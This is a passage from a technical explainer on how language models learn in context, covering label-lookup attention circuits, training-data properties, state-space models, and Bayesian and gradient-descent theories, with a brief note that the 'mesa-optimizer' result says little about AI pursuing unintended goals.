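Each label token stores both its own identity, "foo" or "bar", and the class of the sentence before it, which about twenty heads in the middle layers write there. Later heads read the class through the token's key and the label through its value. Gao and Gao showed this by replacing one demonstration's sentence with one of the opposite class and transferring activations between the two versions of the prompt. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other. A margin of 2 nats means the model favours the correct label about sevenfold. The replacement lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, and keys at the label tokens accounted for 2.35 of that. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class had almost no effect.

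At the final arrow, the model computes the class of "I want my money back." In Qwen3-4B, two heads do much of this computation. About ninety reader heads in the upper layers then match that class with the keys at the label tokens, attend to the labels of the two complaints, and copy "foo". Later layers turn most of what these heads copy into the answer. The reader heads work like induction heads, except that they match a class instead of a repeated token. The class code at the arrow resembles a function vector, so the circuit contains elements of both theories.

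The task takes many attention heads because each has a weak output. No head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats to the answer. Disabling twenty reader heads together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, but disabling any one of them lowered it by at most 0.09 nats.

**The gate.** Most text contains no demonstrations, so looking up a label after every arrow would often produce mistakes. Early heads detect whether any label has occurred twice, and a signal at the final arrow then opens the lookup. Without the signal, the readers put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, because attention has to go somewhere. A reader's total attention to the matching labels is

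*m* = *n*eᴸ / (*n*eᴸ + (*N* − *n*) + *r* + eˢ)

where *n* of the *N* demonstrations match, *L* is the strength of a match, *S* is the pull of the first token, and *r* covers the rest of the prompt. The gate mainly lowers *S* relative to *L*. With made-up values of *n* = 2, *N* = 4, *L* = 2 and *r* = 1, lowering *S* from 4 to 1 raises *m* from 20% to 72%. In three strong readers, the measured drop was between 1.75 and 3.65 nats.

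This explains why repetition matters. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% of the time with two, and 96% of the time with six.

The reader heads favour recent labels, and about two dozen "brake" heads counteract this by pushing against the most recent one. Disabling the brake heads raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, but left the model biased towards the most recent label. The recency bias that Zhao's group measured in GPT-3 may therefore remain because such heads compensate imperfectly. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) also reports heads that suppress answers among candidate function-vector heads in Pythia models.

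To test the whole account, Gao and Gao kept 189 named heads working at the final arrow and replaced the outputs of all other heads there with typical values. The margin on arbitrary labels was higher than in the intact model. This is good evidence that they had found the heads that read out the answer, but the experiment did not test the earlier storing steps. The gate is less well understood, because they could not identify the source of about half of the signal that distinguishes repeated from unrepeated labels.

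The same stages appeared in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with different heads and a much weaker gate in Llama. The evidence covers short sentences, mostly two classes and up to twelve demonstrations. Even on these short sentences, the attention formula failed when extended to eighteen demonstrations. The circuit also cannot use a distinction that the model does not already represent. No number of demonstrations taught the model to sort words by whether their length was odd or even. Accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71% when the experimenters wrote the class directly into the activations.

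### Flipped labels and model size

Wei and colleagues reported that only large models follow flipped labels. Gao and Gao looked for the cause in four sizes of Qwen3, using prompts with meaningful labels, in both usual and flipped versions. In both versions, they counted the answer implied by the demonstrations as correct and took the model's margin for that answer. Half the sum of the two margins measures the influence of the demonstrations, and half the difference measures the influence of the label words' meanings.

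| Weights | Margin, usual labels | Margin, flipped labels | Pull of demonstrations | Pull of word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | +0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | +0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | +1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

All values are in nats, and the +0.14 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even the smallest model has readers, brakes (heads that suppress word meaning) and a working gate. As model size increases, the demonstrations' influence grows faster than that of word meaning, and the brakes become stronger in total. An ability that seems to appear suddenly at a certain size can therefore come from a gradual change in the balance between parts that smaller models already have. However, four models from one family are a small sample, and the link between the brakes and the flipped-label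 margin is a correlation.

The parts of the circuit form in a fixed order during training. OLMo-2 7B could already copy a repeated label at its earliest checkpoint, after 42 billion tokens, but matching by class appeared later, by 630 billion. The 1-billion-parameter version had not learned to match by class after 4 trillion tokens. Olsson's group had earlier seen the token-loss difference level off by about 5 billion tokens.

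Gao and Gao also trained small transformers from scratch and found that whether a gate forms depends on the training data. The models learned the lookup without a gate if unrepeated labels were as reliable as repeated ones. When only repeated labels helped predict the answer, a gate formed in all four runs that learned the task.

### What training data must contain

Training on ordinary text produces in-context learning, even though such text does not consist of labelled examples. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on handwritten characters from many alphabets to find out which properties of the data matter (*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*). Each sequence had eight labelled images followed by a test image. A character kept its label throughout training, so the model could memorise the label in its weights or,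 if the character was among the eight, look it up in the context.

To distinguish these strategies, the team tested in-context learning on new characters with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, and memorisation on familiar characters whose labels appeared nowhere in the context.

In-context learning needed "bursty" data, in which an item is rare overall but occurs several times when it appears, like a person's name in a novel. In bursty sequences, the test image's class appeared three times among the eight examples. In-context learning also needed many classes, and improved as their number rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800. Giving each written character several possible labels or more varied drawings also helped, since both make memorisation harder.

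In these experiments the classes were equally common, and the models that learned from context memorised little. Language models can do both. Chan and colleagues suspected that the reason is the skewed frequency of words, which follows Zipf's law:

p(class of rank *x*) ∝ 1 / *x*^α

When the exponent α was 0, all classes were equally common and the model learned only from context. With strong skew, it memorised the common classes and lost in-context learning. At α = 1, where the most common class is ten times as frequent as the tenth, it did well at both memorisation and in-context learning. Natural languages also have an exponent of about 1. The match is suggestive, but Chan and colleagues note that the best value may differ under other training conditions.

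In-context learning can also fade with further training. Some of their models used the context at first, then shifted to memorised labels. In 2026, Kapl and colleagues saw the same rise and decline on this task, and found that models with reused layers kept the ability better than an ordinary transformer of equal depth.

### Recurrent and state-space models

Chan and colleagues trained two kinds of recurrent network on the same data as the transformer. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and keep a fixed-size summary of what they have read. Neither a simple recurrent network nor an LSTM, which can retain information for longer, ever beat chance at in-context learning, although both had as many layers and weights as the transformer. This gave reason to suspect that attention was essential.

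State-space models such as Mamba have since shown that in-context learning doesn't require attention. They compress the past into a state of fixed size, and the input controls what they keep. Early results were mixed. *Jamba* (2024) found that pure Mamba struggled with in-context learning, while a hybrid with some attention layers did about as well as a transformer. But *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025) proves that Mamba can learn to fit a line to the examples in its context, with an error bound comparable to that for transformers.

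Wang and colleagues compared transformers, Mamba, its successor Mamba2 and two hybrids, all with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and found that all of them could learn flipped labels from the prompt. Transformers gained most from additional demonstrations. Function vectors worked in Mamba but had little effect in Mamba2, which suggests that Mamba2 uses a different mechanism. In the hybrids, function vectors were mainly in the attention layers.

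Attention may even require more memory than a state-space model. On one controlled task, *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that the smallest transformer to score above 0.8 used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2 model to do so. The 2022 failure therefore applies to the older recurrent designs in that experiment, not to every model without attention.

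### Memorising, generalising, and generalising for a time

Chan's group showed that the variety of the training data matters. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined how much variety a network needs, and why. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from *K* Markov chains, each with ten states. A Markov chain moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each training sequence came from one of the *K* chains.

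There are two good ways to do this. The network can store all *K* chains in its weights and use the sequence to work out which one it is seeing. This needs little context but fails on a new chain. Or it can estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself:

p(next state is *b*, given current state *a*) ≈ (times *b* followed *a*) / (times *a* was followed by any state)

The second method, estimating the probabilities from the sequence, works for any chain. An induction head does this by attending to every state that followed an earlier *a* and averaging them. In the first method, the network builds a summary of the whole sequence that identifies a stored chain, and later layers use this summary to retrieve the chain's probabilities. Both methods count as in-context learning, though the first resembles task recognition and the second resembles task learning.

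At first, every network predicts states only by how often they occur in the sequence. What it does next depends on *K*:

| Number of training chains | Later behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below *K*₁* | Memorises the chains |
| Between *K*₁* and *K*₂* | Generalises to new chains for a time, then memorises |
| Above *K*₂* | Generalises and continues to do so |

Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold as a race. The induction circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, so it appears only if the memorising circuit has not formed first. Between the thresholds, the network generalises early on, but storing the chains would predict the training data still better, and continued training eventually finds that solution. The loss of generalisation is then a form of overfitting. The time it lasts grows as *K* approaches the upper threshold:

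duration ∝ (*K*₂* − *K*)^(−γ), with γ ≈ 2

Halving the distance to the threshold thus makes generalisation last about four times as long. Above the threshold, the network apparently cannot encode and retrieve the individual chains reliably, so memorisation never takes over. The upper threshold is less certain than the lower one, because Gibson and colleagues infer it partly from this curve, and no finite training run can show that a network will generalise forever.

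## Two theories of the computation, Bayesian inference and gradient descent

The small networks that Gibson and colleagues trained either identified a stored Markov chain or estimated a new one from the sequence. There are two theories of what in-context learning computes more generally. In the Bayesian theory, a model infers what kind of text it is reading and predicts accordingly. In the gradient-descent theory, the model fits a small model to the demonstrations using gradient descent, as developers do in training, but within the forward pass.

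### Inferring a latent concept

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) treats every document as the product of a latent concept, a hidden topic or task that makes some sequences of words more likely than others. In short biographies, for instance, a nationality tends to follow a name, and an occupation tends to follow the nationality. To predict such a text well, a model has to infer from the opening words that it is a biography. The paper proposes that in-context learning is the same inference applied to a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model infers the concept that links names to nationalities and completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

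In symbols,

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model predicts what each concept would produce next, then averages these predictions, giving more weight to concepts that fit the prompt. The weight p(concept | prompt) is the posterior, and it follows from Bayes' rule:

p(concept | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | concept) × p(concept)

Here p(concept) is the prior, which reflects how common the concept was in pretraining.

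Suppose that only two concepts are possible. Concept A has a prior of 0.1 and concept B a prior of 0.9, but each demonstration is three times as likely under A. The odds start at 1 to 9, and every demonstration triples them:

| Demonstrations | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 : 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 : 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 : 9 | 75% |
| 4 | 81 : 9 | 90% |

A few demonstrations can thus make an initially unlikely concept dominant. Both the inputs and the labels count as evidence, which fits Min and colleagues' finding that demonstrations with random labels still help.

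A prompt is an odd document, however. Biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such joins between demonstrations can mislead the inference. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of demonstrations grows, if the right concept is distinguishable. A concept is distinguishable if the text inside each demonstration favours it over every other concept by more than the joins can count against it. Longer demonstrations make this condition easier to meet. If another concept is too similar to rule out, its predictions are similar too, and Xie and colleagues proved that the error still shrinks as demonstrations get longer.

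The proof assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly, that the prompt's concept occurred in it, and that a hidden Markov model (a process that emits tokens as it moves between unseen states) generated each text. Real text does not meet these conditions. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

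The team tested the idea by building GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. Transformers and LSTMs trained on it learned in context, and their accuracy rose with both the number and length of the demonstrations. In-context learning failed when all the documents came from one concept. It also failed when the transitions between tokens were random, so variety alone was not enough.

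The transformer also failed on prompts from concepts outside the original five, so GINC reproduces task recognition. The theory also doesn't account for the effect of model size. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same pretraining loss but scored 81% and 85% in context, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

### The martingale test

Exact Bayesian prediction has consequences that an experimenter can check without knowing a model's prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used data whose order carries no information, such as flips of a single coin. Statisticians call such data exchangeable. A Bayesian predictor for exchangeable data has the martingale property:

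p(next observation = *z* | data) = p(observation *k* steps later = *z* | data)

Suppose a model has seen 50 coin flips and gives heads a probability of 60%. It then generates 25 more flips from its own predictions, and we record the probability it gives heads on the next flip. That probability will differ between runs, but its average over many runs must still be 60%, because the generated flips contain no new information about the coin. If the average drifts to 70%, the model's predictions have shifted without evidence.

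Falck and colleagues ran three synthetic experiments on Llama 2, Mistral and OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though they used GPT-4 for only some of the tests:

- Coin flips, with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. After 50 real flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more frequent when they generated 100.
- Numbers drawn from a bell curve. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings.
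- Sentences recording whether patients had a symptom and a disease. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed.

They also checked whether the models' uncertainty about the coin shrank at the right rate as the number of real flips grew. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but at nearly the right rate in Mistral and the largest GPT-3.

Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They are right about the exact version of the hypothesis, and the effects of demonstration order on accuracy were already evidence against it. An approximate version is harder to rule out. The team recognised that small errors accumulate when a model continues its own output, and suspected that instruction tuning might explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coins than GPT-3. *Position* (2025), which argues for using networks trained specifically for Bayesian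 prediction, reports that even these networks break the martingale property slightly for the first few generated samples.

### Approximate and resource-limited Bayesian accounts

Whether a prediction counts as Bayesian depends on the prior. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on a limited set of tasks and compared them with two Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor's prior covers only the training tasks, while the generalizing predictor's prior covers the whole range from which the experimenters drew them. Some researchers had called networks that generalize non-Bayesian, because memorizing would fit the training data better. Wurgaft and colleagues replied that networks also have a bias towards simple solutions, and that storing many tasks is complex. They modelled a network's output as a mixture:

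prediction = *P* × memorizing prediction + (1 − *P*) × generalizing prediction

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = γ*N*^(1−α) Δ*L* − Δ*K*

*N* is the amount of training, Δ*L* is how much memorizing lowers the training loss, and Δ*K* is the extra complexity of memorizing, which they estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The complexity term is larger early in training, but the loss term can overtake it as *N* grows. This would explain why Gibson's networks with intermediate numbers of chains generalized first and memorized later.

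Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a formula with three free parameters that predicted the outputs of regression networks with an average *R*² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. The formula also worked for training conditions outside the fit. This answers a possible objection that some prior will make almost any behaviour look Bayesian, because relabelling the behaviour would not predict new conditions. The study's main limitation is that the tasks were artificial and simple enough for two predictors to cover nearly all the behaviour.

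There is also a general reason to expect Bayesian behaviour. The predictor with the lowest average loss over a population of tasks is the Bayesian one whose prior matches that population. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) measured how close small networks come to this predictor. In one task, every sequence used a new code that replaced each of 20 symbols with another. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such codes and training included only 100,000, so memorizing them did not help. After seeing *k* pairs, a Bayesian predictor spreads its probability evenly over the 20 − *k* outputs that have yet to appear. Transformers with 2.7 million weights matched the correct uncertainty to within about a thousandth of a bit.

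In another of their tasks, the network had to recall the partner of one symbol from 16 pairs in the prompt. Transformers scored 100% and LSTMs 0.5%, about chance. The LSTMs' poor recall may explain why they did so well on GINC, where they only had to tell five concepts apart, but failed in the experiments of Chan and colleagues, where they had to find a matching image.

For pretrained language models, the evidence is more mixed. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, replied directly to Falck's group. They accepted that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction, and measured how much the departures cost. If *b* is the Bayesian probability of an outcome and *q* the model's, the expected extra loss in bits is

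Σ *b* × log₂(*b* / *q*)

summed over the possible outcomes. After 256 random binary symbols, it was 0.020 bits for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights and 0.011 for one with 14 billion. With so much data, however, simply repeating the observed frequencies works about as well. Small samples are more informative. After four symbols from an alphabet of four, the 7-billion-weight model's predictions, averaged over orders, were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies, which leave no room for symbols that have yet to appear.

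Chlon and colleagues traced the order effects to positional encoding, which marks each token's position in the sequence. When they trained small transformers without this encoding, reordering the data did not change the predictions.

Models may also discount old evidence. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave open models 100 flips of a coin whose chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. An ordinary Bayesian estimate, which counts all flips equally, fitted the models' predictions only roughly. The fit improved when the estimate multiplied its earlier counts by a constant factor below one at every new flip. With a factor of 0.9, for example, a flip ten steps back counts about a third as much as the latest. Discounting breaks exchangeability, but it is reasonable for anyone who thinks the coin might change. The larger errors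 came from the priors. Every model leaned towards heads before seeing any flips, and models without instruction tuning largely ignored a sentence stating the coin's bias.

*BayesBench* (2026) reports bigger errors in the updates themselves. Models received one flip per turn of a conversation and usually adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. Small models' estimates stayed too close to 50%, and larger models often became far too confident. Chlon's group had used plain sequences of symbols, so the difference in format may explain some of the disagreement.

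The worked example also implies that each demonstration adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 demonstrations of answers that it was initially unlikely to give. The probability of these answers rose along an S-shaped curve, as the theory predicts, but each demonstration added less to the log odds than the one before. Adding a suitable vector to the model's activations shifted the curve, as a change of prior would. Their formula's predictions for held-out settings correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

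### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

The gradient descent theory grew out of work on regression. *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (2023) credits Garg and colleagues (2022) with first proposing linear regression as a way to study in-context learning. They trained transformers on prompts made of input–output pairs from a simple function, such as a linear one. The function changes from prompt to prompt, so the transformer has to infer it from the pairs.

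One attention layer can do this with a step of gradient descent, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). Their layer is linear, which means that it leaves out the exponentials that normally turn matches into shares. Take the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the test input 3. The model to fit is *y* = *wx*, with *w* starting at 0 and a step size of 0.2. The loss is half the average squared error:

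*L*(*w*) = ½ × average of (*wx* − *y*)²

**Gradient descent** uses the slope of the loss, which is the average of (*wx* − *y*)*x*. At *w* = 0 the slope is (−2 × 1 − 4 × 2) / 2 = −5. The step changes *w* to 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the prediction is 1 × 3 = 3.

**By attention.** The keys are the inputs 1 and 2, the values are the outputs 2 and 4, and the query is the test input 3. The layer multiplies each value by the product of its key and the query, adds the results and scales the sum by 0.2 / 2 = 0.1:

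0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 0.1 × 30 = 3

Both routes multiply the same numbers, but attention computes the prediction without computing *w*. The layer also subtracts its new predictions for the demonstrations, 1 and 2, from their outputs, 2 and 4, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. A second layer uses these errors as its values and adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 × 3) = 1.5 to the prediction, which brings it to 4.5. A second gradient step raises *w* to 1.5 and so gives the same prediction, 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. Further steps approach 6, the answer under the true rule *y* = 2*x*.

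This shows that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems. Its predictions almost exactly matched those of one step of gradient descent, even for inputs outside the training range, and its weights matched the constructed ones after rescaling. Deeper networks outperformed ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer, and behaved like a variant that also transforms the inputs at each layer. The match was worse with standard softmax attention. The researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

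Later work has extended the construction. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes softmax attention on an artificial classification task as a form of gradient descent that gives more weight to demonstrations similar to the test input. *Learning without training* (2025) derives one gradient step in another simplified setting and presents this as proof that a model can perform gradient descent.

### What "mesa-optimizer" means here

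Von Oswald's group called their trained transformers mesa-optimizers. They took the idea from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), who used "mesa-optimization" for an optimization process that arises inside a trained network. Training is the outer process, which adjusts the weights over many prompts. The inner process runs during the forward pass and reduces the error on a single prompt's demonstrations.

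In AI safety, the term often comes up with the worry that a network might pursue goals its developers did not intend. The regression result is little evidence for that worry. The inner objective in the example is to reduce errors of 2 and 4 on two pairs of numbers, and it disappears when the prompt ends. A network can do this without having plans or any preference about the world.

### Whether pretrained language models do it

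Some weights can carry out gradient descent, but this does not show that pretraining on ordinary text produces them. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) made this point in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* with three arguments and experiments on LLaMA-7B.

The first argument is that the models had different training objectives. The regression networks trained only on the kind of prompts later used to test them, whereas LLaMA trained on natural text, so gradient descent in the regression networks is weak evidence that LLaMA uses it too.

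Shen and colleagues also compared the construction's weights with LLaMA's. In matrices of LLaMA's size, the construction would make more than 99.99% of the key and query weights zero, and LLaMA's are nowhere near so sparse. This objection is weaker than it seems, because von Oswald's group had pointed out that only certain products of the matrices matter, and much denser matrices can have the same product. A related but more serious problem is that the construction divides by the number of demonstrations, so its weights would have to change whenever that number does.

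The third argument is that the order of demonstrations affects a language model but cannot affect a gradient step, which averages over all the demonstrations. On a news-classification task with eight demonstrations, LLaMA's answers varied more with order than those of copies fine-tuned by standard methods, including methods that can depend on order.

Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA up to eight demonstrations in its prompt, or fine-tuned it on the same ones, and compared the ten most likely next tokens. Reordering the demonstrations in the prompt changed these tokens less than switching to fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning also performed poorly with so little data, reaching 42% on news classification with eight examples and 69% with 512.

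These results are strong evidence against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the whole model. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that in-context learning performs gradient descent on a small model contained in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried updating the value weights of a single layer, but they could not search all possible sub-models and left the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

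Some of the earlier evidence for gradient descent in language models has also weakened. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found that the similarity scores researchers had used were about as high for untrained models, which cannot learn in context, as for trained ones.

Even for regression, the equivalence depends on where gradient descent starts. Earlier proofs assumed that the true weights average zero across tasks and that gradient descent starts from zero. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The initialization determines whether in-context learning is gradient descent*, dropped the first assumption and found that linear attention, even with several heads, performed differently from one gradient step. In the worked example, starting from *w* = 1.5 would require an initial guess of 4.5 for the test input, and the layer needs a source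 for that guess. To narrow the gap, they added a trainable initial guess.

### Two levels of description

The Bayesian theory specifies which predictions a model should make, given the tasks it may face, but not how to compute them. The gradient-descent theory describes an algorithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) connects the two by noting that an algorithm is useful only for a particular population of tasks. For instance, a method close to least squares suits linear functions but may be wrong for decision trees.

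Both theories can therefore be true of the same network. In the regression example, suppose that *w* has a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the outputs contain noise of variance 1. The Bayesian prediction is then

3 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / (1² + 2² + 1) = 3 × 10 / 6 = 5

Two gradient steps predict 4.5 and three predict 5.25. A single step of size 1/3 predicts exactly 5, but that step size would not be exact for other demonstrations. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) generalizes this overlap by deriving a single attention head's output in long prompts as both a gradient step and a simple Bayesian estimate.

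A model's predictions alone therefore cannot establish which algorithm it uses, and different models can solve the same task with different algorithms. Shen and colleagues cite work by Akyürek's group in which small transformers behaved like gradient descent on regression, while larger ones behaved like an exact least-squares solution. In the language models that Gao and Gao examined, the circuit for classifying sentences looked up labels by class, with no step resembling gradient descent. This is evidence against gradient descent for this task, but a lookup could still produce approximately Bayesian predictions.
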